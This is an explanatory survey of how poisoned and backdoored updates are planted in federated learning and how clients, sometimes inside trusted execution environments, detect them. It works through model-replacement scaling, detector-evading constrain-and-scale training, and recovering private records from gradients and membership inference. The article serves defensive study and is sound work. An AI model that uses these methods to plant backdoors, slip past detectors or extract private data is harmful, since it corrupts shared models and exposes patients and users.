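# Trusted execution environments for private client-side detection of poisoned updates in federated learning, and their drawbacks

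## What are federated learning, update poisoning and trusted execution environments?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Hospitals can use it to build a model to analyze scans without handing over their patients' records, and a phone maker can use it to improve a keyboard without collecting what people type. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the result, called an update, to a central server, which combines the updates into a shared global model.

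In federated learning, only the client can see its own data and training, so a malicious client can send a poisoned update, which damages the global model or plants hidden behaviour in it. Some defences ask other clients to test each update on their own data. But an update can reveal information about the data used to train it, so researchers have proposed running the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, is the most complete design of this kind.

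### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave federated learning its name and standard procedure. In each training round, the server sends the current global model to a random selection of clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns it. The server then averages the returned models to produce the global model for the next round.

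A neural network is in essence a long list of numbers, its weights, and the server averages them one by one. Write G(t) for one weight of the global model in round t, L_i for the same weight after client i has trained, and n for the number of clients in the round. The rule is then:

G(t+1) = G(t) + (1/n) × sum of (L_i − G(t))

Suppose a weight in the global model is 1.0 and three clients return 1.2, 0.9 and 1.2. Their differences from the global weight are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.2. The average difference is 0.1, so the new weight is 1.1. The server repeats this for each of the millions of weights in a real model.

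McMahan and colleagues gave more weight to clients with more data. Rieger and colleagues weight all clients equally, as shown here, because a malicious client could otherwise increase its influence by lying about the size of its dataset.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-silo from cross-device federations. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100 of them, and they are nearly always online. In a cross-device federation, the clients are phones or other small devices. There can be up to ten billion of these, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round, and 5% or more of those drop out partway. By 2019, Google was using the cross-device form in its Gboard keyboard and Apple was using it in iOS 13. CrowdGuard mainly addresses the cross-silo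 setting.

### Poisoned updates

Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model useless by raising its error rate on inputs of every kind. If the server simply averages the clients' submissions, one malicious client is enough, because a single extreme value can shift a mean by any amount. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) showed that more robust aggregation rules are also vulnerable. Krum, for example, adopts the one submitted model that lies closest to its neighbours. In every round, the attack computed the submissions that would push the global model furthest in the direction opposite to the one it was moving in. This raised the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier under Krum from 0.11 to 0.75.

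A backdoor is a subtler attack that adds a hidden rule to the model, making it give an output the attacker chose when a certain feature, the trigger, appears in the input. The model otherwise behaves normally. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label cars with a racing stripe as birds without changing its accuracy on the rest of its task. A trigger can also be a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image, or the opening words of a sentence. In one of the paper's text examples, a keyboard model learns to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

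Researchers describe the outcome with two numbers. Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If the model classifies 90 of 100 striped cars as birds, its backdoor accuracy is 90%. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. A competent attacker raises backdoor accuracy without changing main-task accuracy, so the backdoored model can pass any test that doesn't contain the trigger. Rieger and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack, by contrast, can always be noticed because it makes the model less useful.

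*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker alters the training data (by swapping labels, for instance), from model poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the learning process directly. Data poisoning tends to be weak in federated learning because averaging the clients' updates dilutes its effect. With model poisoning, the attacker can counteract the dilution by scaling up the malicious update before sending it.

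In the earlier example, the weight is 1.0. Clients 1 and 2 are honest, but client 3 wants the weight to be 2.0.

| Client 3's behaviour | Client 1's difference | Client 2's difference | Client 3's difference | Average | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.10 | 1.10 |
| Poisoned, unscaled | +0.2 | −0.1 | +1.0 | +0.37 | 1.37 |
| Poisoned, scaled by 3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +3.0 | +1.03 | 2.03 |

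If client 3 sends its target value, the average moves only about a third of the way there. If it instead multiplies its difference by the number of clients and submits 4.0, the weight lands within 0.03 of the target, and that gap comes from the two honest clients' updates.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this model replacement. An attacker who wants the global model to become X submits:

G(t) + γ × (X − G(t))

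Under the averaging rule above, the scaling factor γ equals n. The attack works best late in training, when the honest clients' differences are small and nearly cancel out. An attacker who does not know the right factor can raise it each round and check whether the backdoor works.

Their image experiment had 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. One poisoned update in one round immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting main-task accuracy. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest clients continued training. The backdoor accuracy figure is based on few distinct images, since they tested each trigger on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs.

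*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice. It also describes a slower route, in which malicious clients submit backdoored updates over many rounds, though a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as later training overwrites it. The doubt about realism seems fair for the crude version of the attack: an update many times too large stands out to anyone able to look at it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had anticipated this with a method they call constrain-and-scale, which has the attacker's training minimise:

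α × (classification loss) + (1 − α) × (anomaly loss)

The classification loss covers both the main task and the backdoor. The anomaly loss measures how unusual the update is by the criteria of the detector in use, and α sets how much weight this loss gets. Disguising the update this way usually weakens the attack, but the update no longer stands out by its size.

### Data that differ from client to client

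Malicious updates are much harder to detect when honest updates differ from one another. Honest updates would look roughly alike if every client's examples were drawn at random from one common pool, which would make the data independent and identically distributed (IID). Data in real federations are usually non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs from client to client. McMahan and colleagues note that a model's average error on one client's examples is a fair estimate of its error on everybody's when the data are IID, but can be an arbitrarily bad estimate when they are not.

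*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways clients' data can differ: in labels, features and quantity. One hospital may treat mostly one disease, use a different brand of scanner, or have ten times as many patients as another. Experimenters often simulate label skew by assigning each client a main label and a rate between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly that label dominates. In the most extreme set-up, a client has examples of only one label.

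In the worked example, client 2 was honest, but its difference had the opposite sign from the other two. A filter that discards outliers would have removed client 2, along with anything the model could learn only from its data. According to *GuardFed* (2025), this is a general problem for detectors that find outliers by comparing updates for similarity, because their assumption holds only on IID data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a server should by design accept models that differ substantially from the global one, since learning from unusual data is the main reason to use federated learning, but this tolerance also makes it easier for an attacker to hide a poisoned update.

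### What the server cannot inspect

Any such filter needs access to individual updates. Clients could send their updates to the server unencrypted, but the updates contain traces of private data. For example, an update to a keyboard model can reveal which words the user has typed. Many designs therefore use secure aggregation, a protocol that gives the server only the combined updates.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that hides each client's update with masks that cancel when the updates are summed. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients 1 and 2 agree on 5, clients 1 and 3 on 2, and clients 2 and 3 on 4. If the lower-numbered client in each pair adds the number, the three clients' masks are 7, −1 and −6,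 which sum to zero.

| Client | True difference | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +5 − 2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −5 + 4 | −1.1 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +2 − 4 | −1.8 |
| Sum | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The server gets the correct total of 0.3, and so the correct average, from three numbers that are meaningless individually. The actual protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, which makes each masked value look uniformly random. If a client drops out after the masks are in place, its partners' masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore give one another shares of their secrets, which the server uses to rebuild and subtract the leftover masks. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), this rebuilding is a major bottleneck as the number of clients grows.

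Suppose client 3 now sends its scaled, poisoned difference of +3.0. With the same masks, the server receives 1.0 from it, the smallest of the three numbers in absolute size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the server cannot tell that the sum contains a malicious model or who submitted it. This conclusion is slightly too strong for a federation of three, because the total jumps from 0.3 to 3.1 and an attentive operator might notice. But the operator still could not identify the client responsible, and could do little except discard the whole round.

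This conflict between privacy and detection underlies the subject and persists. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) observes that aggregation rules meant to resist poisoning typically assume access to raw or lightly processed updates. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) notes that stronger privacy often reduces the observability that filtering needs.

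Even a server with full access to every update would usually lack data to test them on. Nobody can spot a rule about racing stripes by reading millions of weights, and the natural way to judge a model is to run it on examples. Some defences give the server data. In FLTrust, the server maintains a reference model trained on trusted data and compares each update with it, as *GuardFed* explains. Rieger and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that the server has such data, and clients who joined a federation to keep their records private have little reason to share them.

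Clients can test updates because they have data to test them on. However, this requires sending each client's update to its peers, some of whom may try an inference attack, which is any method of learning about training data from a model or an update. The TEE lets a client run the test without being able to read the update.

### How a trusted execution environment works

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. So can anyone who controls the operating system, whether an administrator, a cloud provider or an intruder. Encrypting files and network traffic does not prevent this, because a program normally has to decrypt data before it can compute on it.

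A TEE protects data while it is being processed. It runs an enclave, which is an isolated program or virtual machine (a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system). The processor blocks outside access to the enclave's memory, even by software with the highest privileges. It typically also encrypts that memory, so someone who copies the contents of the memory chips gets only ciphertext.

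Isolation alone does not help a distant party, who has no way of knowing whether the enclave exists. The owner of a machine could run an ordinary program and claim that it was an enclave. Remote attestation is the procedure that settles the matter. In outline, and largely as Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, describe it, the steps are these:

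1. When the enclave starts, the TEE computes a hash of its code. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one instruction. This step is called measurement.
2. The TEE produces a report that contains the hash and some additional data. These commonly include a public key belonging to the enclave and a fresh random value, which stops the machine's owner from presenting an old report as new.
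3. The TEE signs the report with its attestation key, a secret key that the chip maker has certified.
4. The distant party checks the signature, either by following a chain of certificates back to the chip maker or by asking an attestation service. A valid signature means that the report came from genuine TEE hardware.
5. The distant party compares the hash with that of the program it expects. If they match, the enclave is running exactly that program.
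6. The two sides agree on an encryption key (by the Diffie-Hellman method, which lets them do so over a line that others can tap), and the distant party sends its data. The operating system in between passes on messages that it cannot decrypt.

In federated learning, the data in the last step would be a client's update, and the expected program would test updates and release only a verdict.

Attestation establishes which code is running, but someone still has to read that code to judge whether it is any good. Attestation also doesn't verify the input data. Rieger and colleagues note that a malicious client can feed manipulated test data to a genuine enclave. Finally, attestation depends on secrets stored in the hardware staying protected, and researchers have found ways to extract data and keys from several TEEs.

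### The main families

The large processor makers each have their own TEEs, which differ in how much they put inside the protected area. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (Casella, 2025) contrasts older TEEs, which isolate applications, with newer ones, which isolate entire virtual machines.

- Intel SGX isolates a single application, or a part of one, from everything else on the machine, including the operating system.
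- Intel TDX isolates a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain, from the host computer and from the software that manages its virtual machines.
- AMD SEV-SNP does the same for virtual machines on AMD's server processors.
- Arm TrustZone, common in phones, splits the processor into a normal and a secure "world" and isolates the software in the secure world from the device's ordinary operating system.
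- Arm CCA, Arm's newer design, isolates virtual machines, in compartments that Arm calls realms.
- Nvidia confidential computing isolates the data and code on a graphics processor from the host machine, and works together with a TEE on the main processor.

SGX keeps the protected area small, but it has limited memory and no access to graphics processors, and adapting existing programs to it takes considerable work. Virtual-machine TEEs run existing software with far less adaptation, but more has to be trusted. Casella writes that with SGX only the enclave can reach the confidential data, whereas with TDX the trusted part includes the guest operating system, all the applications on it and the virtual machine's administrators. This may be acceptable to a hospital that rents cloud servers, because the administrators are its own staff and the data is being protected from the cloud provider. But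 when clients test one another's updates, the validating client runs the machine and must not be able to read the update. The virtual machine therefore has to lock out its own administrator, and the other clients need to confirm through attestation that it does.

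## How can clients detect poisoned updates?

In client-side detection, the server sends models to some clients because they hold the test data that it lacks. These validating clients run the models on their own data and report which ones look wrong. The server uses the reports to decide what enters the global model. The published schemes differ mostly in what the validating client receives: another client's update, an average of several updates, or the finished global model.

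### Why ask the clients?

A server could collect its own test data, but Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield* that this data may not represent the variety of the clients' data. The server's other option is to compare the updates with one another, which is unreliable on non-IID data.

Rieger and colleagues tested several server-side methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Nine of the 20 clients were malicious, and the data were strongly non-IID. With no attack, the model classified 62% of ordinary test images correctly.

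- Krum, which adopts the most central of the submitted models, picked a poisoned one, and backdoor accuracy reached 100%.
- Auror sorts the updates into two clusters and discards the smaller. It caught none of the poisoned updates.
- FoolsGold distrusts updates that are too similar, on the theory that one attacker may be running several clients. It removed all nine poisoned updates along with ten of the eleven honest ones, and accuracy fell to 10%, which is what guessing among ten classes would achieve.
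- Taking the median of each weight kept the backdoor out, but accuracy again fell to 10%.

This was a hard test, since nearly half the clients were malicious and disguised their updates, but the failures follow from the methods' assumptions. Krum assumes that honest updates are close together, and FoolsGold assumes that they are far apart. A real federation can violate both assumptions if, for example, two hospitals have very similar patients and a third has very different ones.

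A second advantage of clients' data is that the attacker doesn't know the other clients' data, and *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) bases its defence on this. The attacker knows the trigger, which the defenders don't, and can adjust a poisoned model until it behaves normally on the attacker's own examples. But the attacker can't check whether the model also behaves normally on everyone else's.

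Validating clients will rarely have examples that contain the trigger, so they have to look for side effects, such as the model becoming worse at recognising ordinary cars because it has learned to call striped ones birds. The main dispute about these schemes is whether a careful attacker can avoid such side effects.

### Testing averages of several updates

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, proposed having clients cross-check one another's work. Testing every update on every client would give the best detection, but it would require too much computation and network traffic. They average the updates in small groups first and have clients test the averages, which they call sub-models. A round goes as follows:

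1. The server shuffles the K updates it has received and averages them in groups of u. This gives d = K/u sub-models.
2. The server sends each sub-model to e randomly chosen clients, none of whom contributed to it. It also limits how many sub-models any one client has to test.
3. Each validating client runs its sub-models on its own data and returns a binary matrix, which states for each sub-model and each class whether the sub-model classifies that class correctly. A yes or no leaves less room for cheating than a score, because a malicious client could report an enormous score for a poisoned sub-model.
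4. The server counts the clients that reported each sub-model as suspect and lowers its weight accordingly.
5. The server averages the sub-models, using these weights, to produce the new global model.

If r clients have reported a sub-model, its weight is:

c = max(v − 4v × (r − 1)² / (e − 2)², 0)

Here v is the weight after a single report, and Zhao and colleagues recommend 0.5. With six testers per sub-model, one report gives a weight of 0.5, two give 0.375 and three give 0. A single report might be a mistake, so it has a limited effect, while reports from half the testers remove the sub-model. The formula makes sense only for one or more reports. At r = 0 it would give an unreported sub-model less weight than one with a single report, so the example below assumes that an unreported sub-model keeps a weight of 1.

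Suppose 20 clients send updates (K = 20) and the server averages them in groups of four (u = 4). That gives five sub-models. Each goes to three clients (e = 3), chosen from the 16 that did not contribute to it, so the round takes 15 tests. As in the earlier example, one weight of the global model is 1.0 and the attacker wants it to be 2.0. The 19 honest clients each send a difference of +0.1. The attacker multiplies its difference of +1.0 by 20 to offset the averaging over 20 clients.

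In the attacker's group, however, the server averages over only four clients. The difference there is (20 + 0.3)/4, or about 5.1, which puts the sub-model's weight at 6.1, far beyond the target. A network with many weights this far off will usually misclassify ordinary inputs as well, and any honest tester can see that. The new global weight then depends on how many testers report it:

| Reports against the poisoned sub-model | Weight given to it | New global weight |
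|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.59 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 1.08 |

With two reports, the result is close to the 1.10 that the server would get if all 20 clients were honest. The updates from the three honest clients in the attacker's group do not count in that round.

The attacker could instead scale by four, the size of the group. The sub-model's weight would then be about 2.1, and the sub-model might well pass the test, but the global weight, averaged over all 20 clients, would reach only 1.3. The scheme relies on this tradeoff, in which a scaling factor small enough to avoid visibly damaging the sub-model also makes the attack weak. An attacker who repeats the weak attack over many rounds is harder for the scheme to handle.

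Malicious testers can also lie. Suppose four of the 20 clients are malicious and one of them is in the group under test, which leaves three among the 16 possible testers. When the server draws three testers, it picks at least two malicious ones in 40 of 560 possible draws, or 7%. Then at most one honest client is left to report the sub-model, which keeps at least half its weight. Malicious testers can also report a good sub-model. If a group is entirely honest, at least two of its three testers are malicious in 14% of draws, which is enough to have its sub-model discarded.

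With non-IID data, a client can't judge a sub-model on classes missing from the client's own data. Each client therefore first tells the server which classes it has enough examples of (more than 100 images of cars, for instance), and the server assigns testers class by class. This requires several clients to hold each class, and it limits the number of sub-models to the number of clients that hold the rarest class. Reporting classes also reveals information about each client's data to the server. A hospital, for example, might not want to disclose which diseases it treats often.

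The experiments used three datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, malicious clients relabelled every 1 as a 5. On KDDCup, a set of network connection records, they mislabelled 2% of the examples as normal traffic. On CIFAR-10, they reused the cars-as-birds backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. In the non-IID runs, each client received two blocks of data, each with a single label.

The main results support the reasoning about group size. When the attacker scaled its update by ten, the sub-model did well on both the main task and the attacker's task only if it contained exactly ten updates. Adding more poisoned updates to a sub-model further lowered its accuracy on ordinary inputs, which made it easier to detect. In a test with ten sub-models, one of them poisoned, giving the poisoned one a weight of 0.75 failed to stop the attack. A weight of 0.5 lowered backdoor accuracy to about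 15%, and a second report lowered it to 10%. Halving the weight of a backdoored model thus reduced the backdoor's success by much more than half, which is better than the arithmetic above would suggest.

Grouping updates also reduces traffic. With 50 updates grouped into ten sub-models and three clients testing each sub-model, the server made 30 transfers of a 3.67 MB model, or 110 MB in total. Sending each update separately to three clients would have taken 150 transfers and about 550 MB.

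These experiments mostly measure model accuracy, so they give no direct figure for the share of poisoned updates that clients catch. They also leave out triggers made of added pixels. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker could not add pixels to an honest client's inputs, but that doesn't hold for a system that accepts images from strangers. The most serious objection, from Rieger and colleagues, is that the test detects an attack only if it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, which a competent attacker tries to avoid.

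### Testing the global model

BaFFLe has clients check the complete global model, so it doesn't show anyone a partial average. The server combines the updates as usual, optionally with secure aggregation, and then asks a random set of clients whether the new global model looks suspicious. If enough of them vote against it, the server discards the round and returns to the previous global model.

The server also sends clients a history of recently accepted models for comparison. Each client uses its own data to measure, for each class, how often each model misses examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it. With ten classes, this gives 20 error rates per model. The client then calculates how much each rate changed from one model to the next.

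Suppose a client finds that successive accepted models misclassified 10.0%, 9.5%, 9.2% and 9.0% of its car images. The error rate fell by small amounts of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points. If the newest model misclassifies 14%, the error rate rises by 5 points. The client uses the local outlier factor to measure how unusual the whole set of 20 changes is. This statistic compares a point's distance from its neighbours with the neighbours' distances from their own neighbours. If the newest model's local outlier factor exceeds the average for recent accepted models, the client votes to reject the model.

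The server rejects a model if the number of clients voting against it reaches a quorum. The quorum must be higher than the number of malicious clients, who could otherwise block honest rounds at will. It must also be low enough for the honest clients to reach on their own, even though some of them will miss the backdoor because they have little data on the affected class. Andreina and colleagues estimate that a group of ten validating clients can tolerate three malicious members if half of the honest ones judge wrongly.

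The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and FEMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, with 3,550. Ten clients trained and ten validated in each round, and the data were non-IID. A single malicious client used model replacement against a global model that was already accurate. None of the validating clients had examples of the backdoor. The table shows the results with a history of 20 rounds and a quorum of five, for three ways of dividing the data between the server and the clients.

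| Who validates | Dataset | Honest rounds rejected | Poisoned rounds accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | CIFAR-10 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% |
| Server alone | CIFAR-10 | 11.4–19.3% | 0% |
| Clients | FEMNIST | 0% | 0% |
| Server alone | FEMNIST | 0–17.9% | 0% |

The clients generally rejected fewer honest rounds than the server did, but this advantage may not come from their data alone. Five of the ten clients had to object to reject a round, while the server decided by itself, so one mistake by the server was enough to reject an honest round. The rates of 0% are limited evidence because each configuration faced only about 15 attacks, with three poisoned updates in each of five runs. The results also depend on the length of the history. With 10 rounds instead of 20, every configuration missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 30 rounds, validation by clients alone missed 20% to 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

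Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker that knew the method and adjusted its update until it passed the test on the attacker's own data. The clients missed 11% of these attacks under one division of the data and none under the other two. The server alone missed a third under two of the three divisions. This supports the idea that an attacker struggles to prepare for data it cannot see. But Rieger and colleagues report that the constrain-and-scale attack got past BaFFLe in their own test.

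Another drawback is that the scheme cannot identify which client sent the poisoned update. The server discards the honest clients' updates along with the poisoned one, and the attacker can try again. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random for each round, about two-thirds of rounds will include at least one malicious client, and the server would discard all of those rounds even with perfect detection. Kabir and colleagues describe this as a denial of service. The history also adds about 200 MB of downloads for each selected client, which compression could reduce to about 20 MB.

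### Newer schemes

Kabir and colleagues call the choice of what to send the "validation subject dilemma", because single updates expose their owners to inference attacks, while testing the global model can halt training. Their solution, FLShield, resembles that of Zhao and colleagues but groups updates by similarity instead of at random. In one version, the server blends each update with others that point in a similar direction. In the other, it sorts the updates into clusters and averages each cluster. Both versions tend to put poisoned updates together, so the grouping harms fewer honest updates.

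Validating clients then report, for each class, how much the blended model's loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) has changed since the last global model. The server removes outlying reports, ranks the models by their worst class and keeps the best half. Reporting by class helps with non-IID data. When each client had one dominant class, reports from clients with different dominant classes were almost as similar as reports from clients with the same one. With 40% of clients malicious, FLShield reduced backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66% to under 2%. But the server always discards half the models, so it loses models from honest clients even when nobody is attacking.

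*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) has clients train the detector themselves. Instead of using a central server, clients publish their models on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls. Each client first trains a network on a public dataset and records statistics about its gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights. The client then uses 45 of these statistics per simulated client to train an isolation forest, a standard algorithm for spotting unusual data points. The clients test each other's detectors, choose one by encrypted vote and use it to examine every update. An update needs more than half the votes to enter the global model.

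FIDELIS was tested on telling cats from dogs, with a quarter of the clients relabelling some of their dogs as cats. From the sixth pass through the data on, the detector caught about 95–100% of poisoned updates. The F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, stayed mostly at 70–75%. If the detector caught every poisoned update, that score would mean it also rejected roughly a quarter of the honest ones. The global model still classified over 98% of images correctly with up to 35% of clients malicious, but the task was easy because it had only two classes and used a pretrained network. Clients in FIDELIS also examine the updates with public data instead of their own, which removes much of the reason for having clients do the checking.

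*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) offers a more promising way to handle non-IID data. Its system, ARGUS, also has no server, so each client exchanges updates with a few neighbours. For each update it receives, a client searches for a small patch of pixels that makes the model assign the client's images to one class. If it finds one that works well, it asks the sender's other neighbours whether they found a similar patch.

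The second step matters because an honest client with mostly car images will produce a model that leans towards "car", which can look like a backdoor. Neighbours find roughly the same patch when the backdoor is real, but different, random-looking patches when it is a false alarm. Clients that relied only on their own searches stopped the attacks but rejected so many honest updates that accuracy suffered badly. With the comparison added, the attack success rate fell from over 70% to below 7%, and accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of that achieved with a perfect filter. The search is designed to find small patches, so a trigger such as a racing stripe would be harder to find.

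*PoCQ* (2026) checks updates without test data. Each client compares the size and direction of a neighbour's update, layer by layer, with the few updates it already holds. This takes half as long as the fastest earlier method in the comparison, but it judges updates by how they differ from one another, which caused problems for the server-side filters.

### What the validating client receives

Averaging over more clients hides each client's update better, but it also dilutes the poisoned update that clients are testing for. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and add random noise to their sub-models for further privacy. FIDELIS, ARGUS and PoCQ let clients see individual updates. CrowdGuard also has clients test individual updates, but inside an enclave.

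| Scheme | What reaches the validating client | What the client tests it with | What happens if the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDELIS, by Carney and colleagues | Every single update | A shared detector and public data | Clients exclude the update |
| ARGUS, by Biswas and colleagues | Single updates from its neighbours | Its own data | The client rejects the update and may eventually eject the sender |
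| *PoCQ* | Single updates from some other clients | Updates it already holds | Other clients can recompute or challenge the verdict |
| CrowdGuard, by Rieger and colleagues | Single updates, readable only inside the enclave | Its own data | The server removes the update |
| FLShield, by Kabir and colleagues | Blends of similar updates, or cluster averages | Its own data | The server drops the lower-ranked half |
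| Sub-models, by Zhao and colleagues | Averages of random groups, with added noise | Its own data | The server lowers the group's weight, possibly to zero |
| BaFFLe, by Andreina and colleagues | The new global model and recent accepted ones | Its own data | The server discards the whole round |

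## What can a client learn from the updates it checks?

A client that receives another client's update can often tell whether a particular record was in the sender's training data and what kind of data the sender holds. Rebuilding the records is much harder after a realistic amount of training, at least for images, though recent results on text are less reassuring.

### Why an update carries data

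For each weight, training computes a gradient, the rate at which the model's loss changes as that weight increases. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient depends on the training example, and in the simplest case anyone who sees the gradient can work out the example.

Take a linear layer with one output. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias. Write x for the input and g for the rate at which the loss changes as the output rises. Then:

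gradient of the weights = g × x

gradient of the bias = g

Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives x. Suppose x holds three measurements from a patient, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and the bias gradient g is −0.4. The weight gradients are then −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20. Dividing each by −0.4 gives 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, which is the patient's record.

If the client sends its trained model instead of the gradient, the recipient can subtract the global model, which it also has, to find how much each parameter changed. With a step size of 0.01, the three weights have risen by 0.0008, 0.0036 and 0.0020 and the bias by 0.004, in the same ratios as before.

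Clients normally train on batches, however, and the examples in a batch add their gradients together. Suppose the batch also contains a second patient, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3). The result depends on the second patient's g:

| Second patient's g | Total weight gradient | Total bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | (−0.16, −0.37, −0.23) | −0.5 | (0.32, 0.74, 0.46) |
| +0.2 | (0.08, −0.34, −0.14) | −0.2 | (−0.4, 1.7, 0.7) |

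In the first row, the ratio is four-fifths of the first patient's data plus one-fifth of the second's. In the second row, the two values of g have opposite signs, so the ratio doesn't lie between the two patients' data.

Real layers have many outputs, or neurons, each with its own ratio. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) explains that if only one example in the batch activates a neuron, that neuron's ratio is exactly that example. A server that tampers with the model can make this happen often. In an attack called LOKI, the server recovered 55 of 64 images from an update that covered eight training steps. A validating client can't tamper with the model alone, because it doesn't control the model that the others train. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of gradient leakage, argues that clients could easily notice such tampering.

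Text can leak more simply, through the first layer of a language model. This layer is usually a table with one row of numbers per word. If the client trains with plain gradient steps and the model doesn't reuse the table to produce its output, training on a sentence changes only the rows for the words in it. Melis and colleagues used this in 2019 to infer which words a client had trained on, assuming that clients sent an update after every batch. If a client sends its update only after many batches, the changed rows still reveal the vocabulary of its whole dataset.

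### Membership inference

Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues point out that this can reveal a diagnosis, because a person whose record was used to train a cancer model very probably has cancer. The attacker must already have a copy of the record, as an insurer or another hospital might.

Most of these attacks rely on models making smaller errors on examples they have trained on. Nasr and colleagues published the first analysis for federated learning in 2019. Their attacker knows some of the training records and uses them to train a second model to recognise others from the gradients, internal activations and losses they produce. An active attacker can also train the shared model to do worse on a particular record, a method called gradient ascent. If a client has that record, its next round of training abruptly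 lowers the loss on it again.

Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*, ran a membership attack from a malicious client against LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s. They trained the model on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attack reached an AUC of 0.95. This is the probability that it ranks a random training image above a random image not used in training, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

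More recent results vary with how actively the attacker interferes. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) used Texas100, a benchmark made from hospital discharge records, with ordinary averaging of the updates:

| Attack | Accuracy, IID data | Accuracy, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 64% | 62% |
| Gradient ascent | 83% | 79% |
| The paper's own poisoning attack | 90% | 90% |

Guessing is 50% accurate if half the test records are members, as is usual. The passive attack is therefore only modestly better than chance on average, but a few people could still be badly exposed. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues recommend also measuring how many members an attack identifies when it wrongly flags few non-members. If an attack identifies 1% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, a flagged record in a balanced test is ten times as likely to be a member as not, even though the attack's average accuracy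 is barely above 50%.

Some attacks need no known training records. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues describe one by Li and colleagues that works directly on an update. Each training example pulls the model in some direction, and in large networks the pulls of different examples are nearly at right angles. Suppose three examples pull a four-weight model by (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The update is their sum, (3, 2, 1, 0), with a squared length of 14. If the attacker subtracts the first example's pull, the squared length falls to 5. If it subtracts the pull of a record that wasn't used in training, say (0, 0, 0, 2), the squared length rises to 18. The attacker can therefore take a fall as a sign that a record was in the training data and a rise as a sign that it wasn't.

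This signal fades slowly as the dataset grows. If n pulls were equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between any one of them and their sum would be 1/√n. For 2,560 examples, the number each client has in CrowdGuard's experiments, that is about 0.02. In a model with ten million weights, the similarity between the sum and an unrelated direction would typically be about 0.0003. Real gradients overlap and change as the model trains, so the true margin is smaller. But an attacker can look for one known record even when the sum contains far too many pulls to separate.

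FedMIA, which *United We Defend* (2026) includes in its evaluation, is probably the attack that benefits most from client-side testing. It compares the clients' models with one another. Suppose an attacker has a patient's record and the models of 20 hospitals. The record has a loss of around 2.0 on 19 of the models and 0.9 on the model from hospital 7. The 19 models show what loss to expect when a hospital doesn't have the patient, so the attacker concludes that hospital 7 does. The attacker then repeats the comparison over several rounds to become more certain.

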